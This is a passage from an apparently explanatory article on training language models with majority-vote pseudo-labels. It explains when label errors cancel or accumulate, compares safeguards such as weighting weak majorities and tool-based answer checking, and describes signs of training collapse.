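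Whether wrong labels do harm depends on how their errors add up. The sum of 100 errors of equal size is only about 10 times as long as one error if they point in unrelated directions, but 100 times as long if they all point the same way. Gradients from correct labels share a direction because skills such as careful algebra help on many questions. On questions where the majority was right, the average cosine between two such gradients was 0.022, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. That is small, but it adds up across the 32,640 pairs in a batch of 256 questions. For the errors caused by wrong votes, the average cosine was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

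Wilson and colleagues derive the size of the part of the update that points away from the correct direction, relative to the correct update. If errors and correct gradients have the same typical size, it is the square root of

ε[1 + (ε*N* − 1)ρₑ]/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where *N* is the number of questions in the batch, ε the share with a wrong majority, ρₑ the average cosine between errors and ρ the average cosine between correct gradients. The table uses ε = 0.25 and ρ = 0.02.

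| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Errors that share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors almost completely, but shared errors never fall below 0.25 here. In a batch of 16, the two hardly differ, because too few gradients add up for a common direction to stand out.

### Random and systematic label errors

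Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the directions of whole updates. Even two updates from correct labels differ if they come from different questions. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.61, and the cosine between an update from majority votes and one from correct labels was 0.60. After correcting for the variation between questions, they estimated the cosine between majority-vote and correct-label updates at 1.00. The estimates for all five models tested were between 1.00 and 1.01 (sampling error can push them slightly above 1).

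They then flipped some of the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. Both versions flipped the same share of rewards. The table shows the corrected cosine between each version's update and the update from correct labels.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
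| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shorten the expected update but don't change its direction. When 30% of rewards are flipped at random, a right solution is rewarded 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The average difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.4, so the expected update is 40% as long. Under the length rule, the model instead learns on every question to prefer short solutions, and at a 30% flip rate this outweighs its preference for right ones. The 1.04 is less certain than the other values because the updates at that flip rate were too noisy for a confidence interval.

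The flips behind these results changed the rewards of single solutions, whereas a wrong vote mislabels a whole group, so the results don't mean that training tolerates wrong majorities on 30% of questions. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of the solutions in this comparison. The comparison also leaves out questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because correct labels provide no training signal there. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated direction hardly changed. But the part of the update that pointed elsewhere grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the correct update, so questions that a model can't solve at all add noise.

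Rahman and colleagues more closely simulated a wrong majority vote by replacing the right answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer for a share of 2,048 training questions. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose about as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. The share of wrong labels a model can tolerate thus depends a lot on its prior knowledge of the subject.

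### Why correct labels still did better

Training on votes might be expected to give the same result as training on correct labels if both push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base each way, on the same questions in the same order. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| Labels used in training | Single answers | Vote among 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
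| Majority votes | +23.7 points | +2.6 points |
| Correct answers | +26.2 points | +9.9 points |

Training on majority votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have given after a vote. It also corrected some majority answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, although the model hadn't trained on them. That is 20%, compared with the 7% that chance differences between samples would produce. Training on correct labels improved the majority answers much more.

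Wilson and colleagues don't have a full explanation. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so errors within a single batch probably aren't the cause. Small errors may add up over many steps. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the steps' errors had been unrelated. The effect was small over these nine steps, but the collapses happened in much longer runs.

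The training evidence is also narrow. It comes from one model and runs of 26 steps, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The comparison of update directions is stronger evidence because it covers five models from two families.

### When to expect cancellation and when collapse

The two analyses are compatible because Wang and colleagues address whether a question's label is wrong, and Wilson and colleagues address how much a wrong label affects training once the algorithm has added it to the others. The training runs differ in ways that change this effect.

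| Model and questions | Number of questions | Times the model saw each question | Questions per batch | Result of training on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics (Wilson and colleagues) | 29,000 | at most once | 256 | improved |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science (Rahman and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 30 before the collapse | 64 | improved, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AIME 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | 30 | up to 240 | 24 | collapsed |
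| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 1,351 | up to 80 | 32 | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, AMC (Wang and colleagues) | 83 | up to 80 | 16 | 22.0% → 33.6% |

Errors cancel out only when the model trains on many different questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared, useful part of the gradients overtakes the part specific to each question at about 37 to 66 questions per batch, depending on the model. Three of the runs in the table used fewer. Errors also stop canceling over time when a model sees the same question dozens of times, because the same wrong vote pushes it in the same direction each time.

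Small batches and repetition don't always cause a collapse, as the AMC run shows. The type of answer may also matter, because a wrong number on a competition problem is usually specific to that problem, while the letter C or the number 0 can be the answer to any question. A widely held misconception would also produce the same error on many questions, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail in such cases. None of these runs isolated a single factor, so the table suggests causes but doesn't prove them.

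A designer can make cancellation more likely by using large batches of new and varied questions. Taking the votes from the current model also helps. When Wilson and colleagues used votes from the model before training, the labels were nearly as accurate (33% correct instead of 35%) but produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. Methods such as MACA that collect the labels for a whole training cycle in advance may have the same problem.

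### Giving weak majorities less weight

RESTRAIN, a method by Yu and colleagues (2026), reduces the influence of answers that win only a weak majority. According to figures compiled by Wilson and colleagues, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, while training on correct labels raised it to 51.4%. OctoThinker-8B reached 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with correct labels. On mathematics alone, RESTRAIN gave Qwen about 80% of the gain from correct labels, a smaller share than across all six benchmarks.

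Wang and colleagues adjust the training signal in a similar way. Their method pairs solutions that match the pseudo-label with solutions that don't, as DPO does. When the vote is weak, it gives more weight to pairs in which the model already prefers the matching solution. These pairs require little change, so the update is smaller. Suppose the model's preference for the matching solution is 0.8 in one pair and 0.4 in another, so the pairs push the model by 0.2 and 0.6. If 90% of the samples agree, the pairs get weights of 0.60 and 0.40, and the average push is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.36. If only 25% agree, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, and the average push is 0.28.

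With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics, this method raised accuracy from 53.6% to 64.7%, while TTRL lowered it to 46.0%. Wang and colleagues report that this method matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 comparisons. But two of these 24 are AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed.

This safeguard can catch votes that might have gone the other way with new samples, but those collapses show that it barely weakens the update when a wrong answer is nearly unanimous. Once all samples agree, the method has no pairs to compare and skips the question, so it can't correct a model that always answers 0.

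The same limit applies to another part of the method, which stores a model's solutions to a problem the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions again. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, because the model forgot fewer solutions. But if the first unanimous answer was wrong, the model would train on that mistake again even when a later vote picked the correct answer.

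### Checking answers with a tool

A tool can provide evidence that doesn't come from the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a separate language model turns each solution into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets more votes, typically five instead of one.

Suppose six of ten solutions give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. One of the six passes the check, and two of the four do. If each solution that passes counts as five votes and each of the others counts as one, the wrong answer gets 5 + 5 = 10 votes and the right one gets 2 + 10 = 12, so the pseudo-label changes to the right answer.

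The method did better than plain majority votes in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 20.8% with the method and 15.8% with plain votes. On MATH-500, it rose to 74.6% and 73.0%. With only 16 checked samples per question, accuracy on AIME reached 20.0%, compared with 15.8% for 64 unchecked ones, and training used 60% fewer tokens. The largest difference was on knight-and-knave puzzles, where a logic program can check the whole solution. Training on plain votes lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%.

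The checks were right only about 73% to 75% of the time, because the model that writes the programs makes mistakes. Discarding every solution that failed the check was therefore less reliable than giving extra votes to those that passed. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the labels became less stable than those from a plain majority vote.

As with the word problem about 12 and 20, a tool catches errors in calculation better than errors in understanding. For the sugar problem, a program would return 68.4 instead of the final answer of 0. But extra votes alone wouldn't fix the label if every sample answered 0 and failed, because each would keep its one vote and 0 would still win. A designer should therefore also skip any question on which no solution passes.

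### Noticing that the right answer is vanishing

Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect when training on majority votes eliminates correct answers. In the exponential example, 16 samples still include a correct answer 89% of the time after three rounds, so a tool or a person could find it, but after ten rounds they usually couldn't.

Without labels, a program can detect that an answer is disappearing, but not whether it is a mistake the model is correcting or the right answer. One response is to save a few solutions for each answer that had substantial support at the start, and to check a question when the main alternative to the majority answer falls below some level, such as 10% of the samples. This misses answers that the model rarely gave to begin with.

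On labelled questions, a designer can measure the loss by tracking the share of questions on which at least one sample is right. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that training on votes eliminated more right answers than training on correct labels. After ten steps, at least one of 64 samples was right on 86.2% of problems with votes and 85.5% with correct labels.

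### Stopping early and the warning sign

Stopping early would have preserved the gains in the science run, since accuracy improved before it collapsed. But a user without labels wouldn't know when the decline began, so Wang and colleagues reported the accuracy at the end of each run instead of the best accuracy along the way. The user couldn't detect the decline from the reward, which measures agreement and can keep rising throughout a collapse.

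Training may be amplifying shared errors if agreement rises while accuracy on a fixed set of labelled questions does not. These questions should be of the same kind as those in the training set but should never be used for training. Rising agreement alone is normal. When Wilson and colleagues trained with correct labels, the average share of sampled answers that matched the most common one still rose from 38% to 55%.

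With 200 labelled questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a fall of ten points but not one of two. The designer should track the accuracy of both single answers and the vote, because single answers can improve a lot while the vote hardly changes. Recording the most common final answers takes almost no extra work and would reveal a model that answers 0 to every question.

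Stopping limits the damage but doesn't undo it. In the exponential example, the wrong answer gains 11 points in the first round, before any trend is visible. If the labelled sample shows no gain, Rahman and colleagues recommend preparing the model better instead of training it longer. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning and correct final answers. Training on majority votes then improved the model, and it helped more if the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Preparing the model with the same problems but without the reasoning didn't work. The remedy relies on correct solutions from outside the model, which a majority vote can't supply.
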